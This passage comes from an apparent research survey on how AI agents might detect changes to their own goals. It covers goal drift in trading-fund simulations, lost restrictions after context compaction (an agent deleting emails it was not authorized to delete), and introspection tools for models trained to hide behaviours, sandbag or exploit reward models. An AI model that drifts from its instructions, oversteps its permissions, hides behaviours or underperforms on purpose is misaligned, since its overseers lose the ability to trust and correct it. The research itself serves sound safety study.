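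One way to tell the two cases apart is to return the agent to conditions it has met before. Different behaviour there would suggest that its goal has changed. But if the warehouse robot hauls red crates out of aisle 4 and still passes them by elsewhere, as it did in its old log, its goal may have been "whatever stands in aisle 4" all along.

The agent may, however, detect that its circumstances have changed. By the delay formula, a detector of changed dynamics would notice the rewired conveyor after about five crates if it were allowed one false alarm per 10,000 crates. The robot could then infer that an old ambiguity now has consequences, but only if it knows which other reward functions would have fitted its training and can work out what each implies under the new probabilities.

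The CoinRun agent had no such list, but it had a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest beside the end wall. When the experimenters made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place the critic valued most. A monitor could have detected this conflict between the agent's policy and its critic, but neither was tracking the coin.

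An agent can notice without a reward that two targets no longer coincide. The 2023 follow-up describes an agent called ACE that kept learning in levels with moved coins, received no reward information there, and generalized correctly to the coin. But moved coins show only that the coin and the right-hand end are now different targets, so an agent needs a further assumption to prefer the coin. In this case the assumption was correct.

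### Acting on several candidate goals

Designers can give the agent a list of alternatives. In *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced, the robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. If $w^*$ lists the true weights on features such as grass and dirt, the probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is

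$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average amount of each feature the robot encounters when it follows $\tilde w$ in training, and $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. If training contained no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero. Every possible weight on lava then fits the evidence equally well, and the robot stays uncertain about it.

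The robot then picks the route that does best under the least favourable of the plausible reward functions. In simulated terrain where 5% of the test squares were lava, this method reliably kept the robot off the lava in the simple versions of the task. The method did worse when the stated reward depended on a classifier that had never seen lava and could mistake it for the target.

A robot that plans for the worst case would choose the storeroom, which guarantees 0.5 points, because the rewired conveyor may bring only 0.1. But if the second goal is correct, the robot gives up 7.6 points on every crate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. A robot that minimized its greatest possible regret would also be cautious, but it would choose the conveyor, where it can lose at most 0.4 points compared with the best choice.

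Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If the designer sets the value of the starting position to zero under every candidate reward function, an uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other options, such as preferring actions whose reward varies little across the candidates.

The robot could instead ask someone. If it considers the two goals equally likely and maximizes its average reward, it will use the conveyor and expect 4.1 points per crate. A truthful answer would let it choose correctly under either goal, raising the expected reward to $(0.5 + 8.1)/2 = 4.3$ points per crate. Asking once therefore adds an expected 20 points over a run of 100 crates, but only 2 over a run of 10. If the operator time needed to answer is valued at 5 points, the robot should ask only before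 the longer run.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be key to the problem. An agent will ask them only if it recognizes more than one reading. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trained language models to cover several readings of an ambiguous request, which improved recall by 8–12% over ordinary fine-tuning on examples. When most training requests were unambiguous, training reinforced the habit of giving a single answer, much as the mouse's habit survived because the revealing mazes were rare.

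Asking also fails if the person cannot judge the outcome. An operator who never sees the overflow truck may say that everything is fine.

### When the intended goal is missing from the list

Hedging protects the robot only against the alternatives it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method cannot be expected to perform well unless the true reward function, or something close to it, is among the candidates.

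Suppose the robot's two candidates assign rewards of (0, 9) and (0.5, 4.5) to the main and overflow trucks. The overflow truck ruins its cargo, and the true rewards are (2, −9). In training, the conveyor was worth 0.9 under both candidates and under the true rewards. After the rewiring, it is worth 8.1 and 4.1 under the candidates, but its true value is −7.9. Both candidates imply that using it is the right choice, so the robot has no reason to be cautious or to ask.

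Asking a question may not help either. Suppose the robot asks which truck is better, and a manager answers "the main truck". Under the standard model of noisy answers with $\beta = 1$, that reply has a probability of about 0.01% if the first candidate is the true goal and about 1.8% if the second is. If the robot considered the two equally likely beforehand, it now gives the second a probability of over 99%. That goal is wrong, and the robot still uses the conveyor.

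Even the better candidate goal made the person's answer very unlikely. A robot will miss this warning sign if it only compares its candidates with each other. If it also tracks how well the best candidate predicts people's answers, it can begin to suspect that the right goal is missing and ask an open question such as "Where should these crates go, and why?"

Probabilities can also be low because the robot's model of people is wrong. Skalse and Abate show that inference from demonstrations is very sensitive to such errors. If the robot assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, no departure from that assumption is safe in general. If it assumes the standard pattern of noisy choices and needs to rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about the amount of noise. They also cite a finding that being wrong about which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic.

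The check on predictions also depends on the robot asking people questions. If it asks only when its candidates lead to different actions, it will never test an assumption they all share. To do that, it would have to ask some questions even when every candidate leads to the same action.

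## Drift from a stated goal during a long task

An agent can also abandon a goal that its instruction states clearly. In *goal drift*, the goal an agent pursues gradually departs from the stated goal during a task. Suppose the warehouse robot runs on a language model, and the text the model reads at every step begins with the instruction to bring blue crates to the dock. All day, workers remark that the red crates are in their way. The robot moves one red crate, then a few more, and by evening it spends nearly all its time moving red crates.

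An agent is better placed to notice drift from a stated goal during a long task than any other change to its goal. In the formula for a policy, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$, the policy $\pi$ and the instruction $g$ stay the same throughout the task. Only the history $h_t$ changes, and the agent can read both the history and the instruction. If someone had overwritten the instruction or retrained the model, the agent might have nothing left to compare its current goal with.

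### Drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal was either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and it was set in the *system prompt*, a standing instruction at the start of the text. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent could look up emissions and trade stocks. The stocks were either fast-growing heavy emitters or slow-growing clean companies, so no purchase served both goals. In an example from *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, analysts forecast growth of 8% to 11% per quarter for the heavy emitters and under 2% for the clean companies.

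The experimenters then pressured the agent with news of more successful rivals, emails from unhappy investors and staff, and distracting technical questions. Once it began to drift, it also received articles praising its new direction. No message told it to change its goal. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, for example by describing pensioners who would suffer from low returns.

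To measure drift, Arike and colleagues calculated the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its instruction. They compared this share, $\phi_e$, with the share $\phi_b$ from a run without pressure:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Each result averages 20 pairs of runs.

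When the system prompt told the agent to maximize profits, all four models drifted heavily. After 30 quarters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A longer prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift under the shorter prompt may therefore have been a judgement about what the fund wanted, since a manager told to maximize profits might reasonably listen to the fund's investors.

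A harder test required the agent to change course by itself. Its instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then to minimize emissions and sell the fund's holdings in heavy emitters. Nobody told it when the fund had passed the threshold. The experimenters let the agent pursue profit for up to 64 quarters, then scored the next ten quarters. They also measured *drift through inaction*, the extra share of the final portfolio that still consisted of heavy emitters.

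GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but its drift score for inaction was 0.72 after 64 quarters under pressure. The agents were generally more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy stocks they should have avoided.

Arike and colleagues concluded that agents drift mainly because they imitate their own earlier actions. Distance from the instruction does not seem to explain the drift, since most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length. When they erased the agent's history but left its portfolio intact, drift no longer grew with the length of the profit-seeking phase. The results of a further test, which filled the history with random sentences, were consistent with this conclusion, but most of the correlations were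 not statistically significant.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their prompt added that the agent should reinvest its existing holdings as well as its new budget. They also used a measure that returns to zero if the agent corrects itself:

$$GD_t = \frac12 - \frac12\cdot\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

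where $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{wrong}}$ are the amounts invested in stocks that fit the instruction and stocks that do not. If 80% of the money is in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones, the score is 0.2.

Menon and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The models were told to maximize profits and put under pressure to cut emissions. They showed almost no drift in 30 quarters, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did drift.

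The experimenters then gave the newer models the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted, and let them continue for ten quarters under the same system prompt. They did the same with histories in which GPT-4o mini had first pursued a temporary emissions goal. In a separate *goal reversal* test, each model continued from its own history after the experimenters had replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal.

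| History before the test | Models that reliably followed the system prompt | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| None: 30 quarters under pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini drifted |
| 30 quarters of a drifted GPT-4o mini run | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking adopted the drift |
| GPT-4o mini, with a temporary goal for 16 quarters | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | Most other models kept some drift |
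| GPT-4o mini, with a temporary goal for 32 quarters | GPT-5.1 | Most other models named the right goal but pursued it incompletely |
| The model's own 15 quarters under the opposite goal | GPT and Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking kept the old goal |

Some models seem to have taken their goal from the history. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B praised a renewable-energy holding for reinforcing the fund's "commitment to sustainability", although its instructions were to ignore emissions. Others knew the right goal but only partly acted on it, putting new money into fast-growing companies while keeping the clean stocks they had inherited. In a run of its own, Qwen3-235B called two such stocks prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

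Menon and colleagues also tested whether the models would obey the system prompt when a user message directly contradicted it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always obeyed it. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. Evidently, a model that reliably puts the system prompt above a user message can still be misled by the history in its context.

The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to prioritize by medical need. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift in this test, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Drift scores can also count deliberate refusal as drift, since an agent that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front may know its instruction and refuse to follow it.

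### Losing the goal and losing what it refers to

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In *commitment drift*, the goal drops out of the text that the agent works from. The warehouse robot would show this if its instruction had dropped out, its recent messages were all about aisle 4, and it spent the evening tidying that aisle. In *binding drift*, the goal's words are still in the text, but the agent loses track of what they refer to. The robot would show this if it still read "bring blue crates to the dock" but, after hours of messages about loading at the side gate, took "the dock" to mean the gate.

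The robot can detect commitment drift by rereading a stored copy of the instruction, but it can't detect binding drift this way, because it would misread "dock" in the stored copy too. To detect binding drift, it needs a record of what "dock" meant at the start, such as the dock's coordinates, which it can compare with the coordinates of its latest deliveries. However, comparing coordinates won't show that the robot has stopped delivering crates altogether.

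Arjmandi tested the distinction on an agent that plays puzzle games. Ordinary code, separate from the language model, stores the agent's plan and presents it at every step. Another component links each goal to the objects it concerns. When Arjmandi switched off the stored plan, the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from 0.00 to 1.00. This result comes from one game, and Arjmandi could calculate the rate in only two of three runs.

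The jump is less impressive than it looks, because with the store switched off, the program still computed what the plan would have been and scored the agent against it, but never showed it to the agent. Departing from an unseen plan is different from forgetting an instruction.

The experiment produced no binding drift. The rate of binding errors was 0.00 wherever Arjmandi could measure it, even without the component that links goals to objects, because other code still checked where each action landed. An early bug in that code credited 96 actions in one run to the wrong objects, which looked like drift, so a check on what words refer to can raise false alarms. The agent completed no level in 52 runs. The distinction is useful for choosing checks, but there is little evidence so far of how often each kind of drift occurs.

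### What an agent needs in order to notice

An agent can notice that it has drifted from its stated goal if it still has the original instruction and compares its recent actions with it, provided that its earlier off-goal actions don't distort the comparison.

During a long task, an agent may lose the instruction that states its goal, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the text approaches that limit, the software usually has the model summarize the earlier text, then replaces that text with the summary. This is called *context compaction*. If the replaced text included the instruction and nobody stored a copy, the agent can compare its conduct only with what the summary preserved.

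The summaries an agent writes during a long task tend to preserve the task but omit the restrictions on it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Across all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

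Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule rarely has a way back. The goal itself survived, partly because the agents could reread their own files and see what they were building. An agent in this position could check its work against its summary, find that everything matched, and still be breaking a rule. (In these runs, cheating began before the first summary, so lost rules do not explain why it started.)

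The same pattern appears when people work with coding agents. In 44 real sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

An agent can break a restriction that is lost when its context is compacted into a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, a user message prompted it to continue without authorizing any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary omitted the restriction and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it.

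When the user repeated the restriction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Some summaries had restated the task as deleting emails, which may have influenced how the agent interpreted the repeated restriction.

Developers can prevent much of this loss by storing instructions separately from the summary. The software in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word and adds the summary after it. This protects the first instruction, but instructions the user adds later are kept only if the summary includes them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy any restrictions into a separate list. This preserved over 90% of the restrictions, compared with an average of 17% for summaries alone.

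The agent must also compare its conduct with the original instruction, not just with its last action. Suppose an agent told to maximize profits moves 2% of its portfolio into clean companies every quarter. If it compares each quarter only with the one before, it sees small adjustments, but after 30 quarters, 60% of the portfolio conflicts with its instruction. Comparing its holdings with the system prompt could reveal the problem much earlier, if the agent has a record of those holdings and knows which stocks fit its goal.

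The comparison can still fail if the drifted agent makes it. The history that caused the drift also contains explanations for the trades, such as the claim that clean stocks protect the fund's reputation, and the agent may accept them again when it judges its own trades. The takeover experiments support this concern, since some models adopted a drifted history even with the correct instruction in their context.

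A fresh copy of the same model, given only the system prompt and a list of trades without the agent's reasons for them, would not have this history to imitate. It should therefore be a better judge, although the experiments on drift do not test this directly. To catch binding drift as well, the copy would need to know what the instruction's terms originally referred to.

### Do agents notice?

There is good evidence that agents drift, but a brief search, mostly of papers from March 2026 onwards, found little evidence that they notice it. Studies usually measure drift from outside. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, for example, measures how often coding agents violate a constraint in their system prompt as they work.

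Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of each run to state the goal they were generally following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a drifted goal. In the test that combined a temporary goal with pressure, GPT-4o mini named the competing goal, or a mixture of it and the original, in a large majority of runs. The answers largely matched the agents' behaviour, so a supervisor who still has the original instruction could use them to detect drift. But an agent that names the wrong goal as its own has not reported a change. The experimenters did not ask whether the goal had changed, so some agents might have noticed if prompted to compare their current goal with the original.

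The clearest sign of noticing comes from a single transcript of the goal reversal test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking said it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and resolved to sell its heavy emitters at once. It had compared its instruction with its conduct and found a real conflict. In the terms of open-world learning, it detected the change but mischaracterized it, because the experimenters had swapped the system prompt and its earlier trades had been correct under the old one.

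GPT-5.1's recovery after taking over from GPT-4o mini is limited evidence that it can notice drift. It may have applied the system prompt afresh each quarter without noticing that earlier trades had departed from it. The drift was also GPT-4o mini's, so the test does not show whether GPT-5.1 would notice its own.

*Goal-Drift Probes* describes simple classifiers that read a small language model's internal activity while it does household tasks in a text-based simulation. The classifiers predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUC of 0.989, where 0.5 is guessing. This shows that the model's internal activity contains information about coming failures, but not that the model itself can use it. A model can also fail at a task without pursuing a different goal.

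Another approach is to give a second model the goal and have it watch the first. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor intervened when a small search agent went off track, for example by repeatedly researching a film after it had already found the actress it needed. The supervisor raised the agent's average score on seven question sets from 42.7 out of 100 to 44.5 without special training and to 49.4 with it. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor made results worse, by 7.1 points when it intervened at every handover. So even a supervisor that knows the goal and has not drifted can do harm by correcting work that was going well. These scores measure success at the task, not how often the supervisor recognized drift.

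To test self-detection directly, experimenters could let an agent drift during its own run, under an unchanged system prompt, and record whether and when it reported the drift. They would also need matching runs without drift to count false alarms. To tell whether an agent had forgotten the instruction or misjudged whether it was following it, they could give some agents a stored copy of the instruction and have a new instance of the model examine the same record of trades.

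## Changes that training makes to a model's goals

Training changes the model itself, whereas in goal drift only the text it reads changes. A neural network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and *fine-tuning* adjusts those numbers using new examples. The engineer fine-tuned the warehouse robot's controller overnight, which changed the robot's pursued goal, and it began hauling every crate in aisle 4. What the robot can notice the next morning depends on what the training left unchanged.

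### The overwritten reference

Suppose the engineer changed everything that could reveal the robot's old goal. Besides giving the robot a new goal, the engineer rewrote the task file, replaced the delivery log with one that shows only trips from aisle 4, and added training examples in which the robot describes aisle 4 as its job. Suppose also that another robot has the same weights and files, but left the factory with the aisle 4 goal and has never had a different one. Any check that the retrained robot can run would give the same result in the factory robot, so a check that detected the retrained robot's change would give a false alarm in the factory robot.

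Everything the robot can consult in the morning is equally likely whether or not training changed its goal (the total variation distance between the two cases is zero), so consulting it does not change the odds that training did. The robot may still know how common retraining is. If the firm gives three in ten of its robots a new goal, 30% is a sensible estimate of the chance that its own goal changed, but the same estimate is equally sensible for a robot that kept its factory goal.

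The argument is valid, but it applies only if its premise holds in full. The two robots would no longer match if one page of the old log survived, or if a dock worker asked in the afternoon where the blue crates had gone.

### What training leaves behind

Real training is rarely so thorough. Developers often fine-tune with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a layer's original weights $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

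$$h = \Big(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\Big)x.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $h$ its output, $r$ the width of the thin matrices and $\alpha$ a scaling factor. If a layer has 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, $W$ contains 25 million numbers, while an update with $r = 1$ requires only 10,000. Until somebody merges the update into $W$ and deletes the original $W$, anyone with access can switch the update off and restore the robot's earlier behavior.

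Even after a merger, a retrained robot would almost never have exactly the same weights as one that had always had the new goal. But the robot can't normally observe its own weights, so it can't use this difference to notice the change unless someone gives it a way to read them.

The simplest such tool is a *checksum*, a short number that a program calculates from a file and that changes with almost any edit to the file. If the robot keeps yesterday's checksum somewhere that training cannot reach, it can tell that its weights have changed, but not whether its goal has. An update that only smooths the steering also changes the checksum, so a robot that is updated every night would find a different checksum every morning, whether or not its goal had changed. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes a more detailed test, a classifier that predicts which of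 a model's weights fine-tuning has updated, but this does not reveal what the update does either.

Comparing the new weights with a saved copy of the old ones can reveal more. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a script that compares the weights before and after an update, extracts the 16 strongest directions of change from each weight matrix, and scores them against every token in the model's vocabulary. The script doesn't run either model, and its results fit on one page. In one example, they show that the update favours "invalid" where the model is about to write "test". A reader can infer from this that the model will now write billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test, but only if they know that the host names in the task end in "test".

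The robot could also run its old and new controllers on stored camera images. The new controller might choose to pick up red crates in aisle 4 that the old one would pass by. The robot can count such disagreements without judging which controller is right, so it could do this correctly even if it already had the new goal. However, the test would miss the change if every stored image of aisle 4 showed only blue crates. The retraining might also have removed the robot's habit of running the test, which is a reason for someone else to keep a copy of the old controller and run the test.

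### What models report without help

Asking the model takes less work than either method. In 2025, Betley and colleagues introduced the term *behavioural self-awareness* for a model's ability to describe a behaviour it learned from examples, without being trained to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated Betley's three experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to manipulate people into saying a secret word, then asked each model about itself.

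After the smallest possible LoRA update to a single layer, the first model gave a fitting description in 100% of its answers and the second in 85%. For two secret words, the rates were 66% and 56%. Adding a single vector to the model's internal activity reproduced these results almost completely.

These are impressive rates for describing a behaviour, but the questions did not test whether a model had noticed a change. One question included the fact that developers had fine-tuned the model to choose between lotteries in a particular way, so the model only had to identify which way. Another was whether the model writes secure or insecure code, which a model that had always written insecure code could answer equally well. The success of a single vector also suggests that the model may not need to compare itself with an earlier version, because a constant push towards risky options may also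 make the word "risk" more likely.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tracked how models described themselves through two rounds of fine-tuning. They first trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful, and then on correct answers or secure code. The models rated themselves on traits such as "good or evil" without seeing examples of their own behavior. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), their average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first round and fell to 0.19 after the second. Across all 15 versions of the models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79.

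The models' self-ratings were less reliable after the repair. The trivia models' measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The smaller models in particular described themselves as largely harmless when they were not. The researchers, not the models, compared the ratings across versions. Each version described itself, and none had to say that it used to be different.

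Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used a stricter test and reached a far more negative conclusion. They measured how models behaved under many conditions in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. For example, they measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would do so 0% of the time in every subject. The table shows average correlations between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation.

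| Information supplied | The model predicts itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| Its measured behaviour under other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 when a different model reads the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

When the models had the exact questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched the target model's behavior better than its own prediction did, with a correlation of 0.35. The word "you" mainly biased predictions in the models' favor. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves, although the data don't rule out a small improvement.

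The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Betley's experiments gave a model one strong, artificial tendency and asked the model for the tendency's general direction. Blandfort and Pawar asked a model where its ordinary tendencies would be stronger or weaker, which is much harder to answer. But their result is more worrying for a robot that has to notice a changed goal. If the robot bases its self-description on a general picture of warehouse robots, retraining may change its behaviour without changing the description.

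### Descriptions that lag and descriptions that keep up

A new preference can guide a model's choices before the model can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had hidden weights $p_i$ on five features of a product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. With every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the model had to learn to pick the product with the higher value of

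$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i x_i.$$

The researchers inferred the weights from the model's choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to state them. At an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, the model's choices already followed the hidden weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those inferred from its choices. By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

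During the interval, the model acted on preferences it described badly. Atkinson and colleagues found evidence that information about the preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce descriptions could perhaps use it. Smaller models in the same family never learned to describe the preferences well, and a Gemma model of similar size learned to do so without a delay.

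Researchers can also train a model to explain itself, but training may change the behaviour being explained. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, that behaviour shifted, and the models partly described what they used to do. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which explanations match the changed behaviour. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to say whether its answer would change if a hint were missing, using labels from the model as it was before training. They also penalized it for departing from its old behaviour, but some of that behaviour still changed. When old and new behaviour implied different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time. The rate was 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, behaviour changed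 more and the explanations fitted the old model better.

An operator who asks what the robot does now wants an up-to-date explanation, but that explanation doesn't record what the robot did before. An outdated explanation could reveal a change if someone compared it with the robot's current deliveries. It would be more dependable for the robot to answer the same questions every evening and store the answers where training can't alter them. With this method, Vaugrante and colleagues' models would have shown a large change between one set of answers and the next.

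### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on to draw such descriptions out of a model. They first made hundreds of fine-tuned copies of a base model $M$, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained one LoRA adapter $A$ to work with all the copies. If $\Delta_i$ is the update that produced copy $i$, $x$ a question about unusual behaviour and $y$ a correct description, training minimizes

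$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\oplus$ means adding an update to the model. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that had been trained not to confess them. An AI agent questioned each model using one auditing tool and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right, which happened 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models. The training against confession had therefore suppressed the models' reports without erasing the information behind them, which is evidence against the premise that training overwrites everything.

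The adapter was much better at listing a model's behaviours than at finding the goal behind them. One model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and had acquired 52 related behaviours. Its answers to 100 general questions revealed 2 of these behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. They never mentioned its goal, which was to get high scores from the reward model. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour per model.

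Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether the adapter could report a behaviour that was already in the base model when they trained the adapter. It reported two such behaviours at rates of 8% and 10%, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours were introduced after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, the models never reported either behaviour. They reasonably count the lower rates as a success, since the adapter could describe something that was normal for its base model. If the adapter were used to detect change, however, those reports would be false alarms. It reports new behaviour more often, but its answers do not distinguish new behaviour from old.

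False alarms are a problem more generally. When a model lacks the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter still tends to report behaviours from its training set. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on two models that deliberately underperformed in tests, which ten earlier methods had failed to catch reliably. It reported some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not deliberately underperform. A single report is thus about twice as likely for a model that deliberately underperforms as for one that doesn't. If 5% of models did so, one report would raise the probability for a given model to only about 10%.

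### Side effects that nobody intended

In these tests, somebody had chosen the behaviour and trained it into the model. The engineer who sent the robot to aisle 4 may simply have wanted better steering. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, therefore collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website, most of them made for purposes that need have nothing to do with safety. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 means full compliance, and grouped the requests into 13 categories such as cyberattacks and fraud. The shift in category $c$ is the difference from the base model:

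$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0).$$

They then trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, and by how much. This is closer to detecting change than the earlier tests were, because the correct answer depends on what the model used to be like.

A standard adapter adds its own output to the combined output of the original weights and the fine-tuning update. If that combined output is 5, it could be 3 from the original weights and 2 from the update, or 5 from the original weights and nothing from the update. Within that layer, you can't tell from the total whether training changed the model. Yoshida and colleagues' *Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter* (DAIA) receives the two parts separately. The separation is imperfect because the inputs to later layers already carry the effects of updates in earlier ones.

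The table gives averages of accuracy and macro-F1, which weights rare and common answers equally. Each figure covers two base models and both the three-answer and five-answer versions of the task.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Always the commonest answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
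| Outside classifier reading the model's activity | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| DAIA | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

Without help, the models did worse than random guessing, which scored about 25. DAIA's advantage over the standard adapter was largest when both the model and the category were new. In that setting, the researchers also varied DAIA's inputs on one base model. Its macro-F1 on the five-answer task was 32.5 when it received the original computation and the update as separate inputs, and 17.5 when both of its branches received the sum of the two. It scored 18.4 with only the original computation and 17.4 with only the update. The adapter evidently needs both, as separate inputs.

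DAIA's absolute results are modest. On the other base model, in the hardest setting, it correctly judged the direction of the shift in 51.9% of cases, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 51.0%. The outside classifier also did better than DAIA on familiar models. The adapter's practical advantage is that it can write a report of what changed, and DAIA's reports scored higher than the standard adapter's in every setting. The method works only while the original weights and the update remain separate, because merging them removes the reference DAIA depends on.

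### Inserting a concept into a model's activity

A different line of research changes a model's internal activity directly and asks whether the model can tell. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the *activations* of Claude models, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, while they processed a word such as "bread". Subtracting the average for other words leaves a vector $v$ that represents the concept. Lindsey added this vector to the activations at one layer, with strength $\alpha$,

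$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about.

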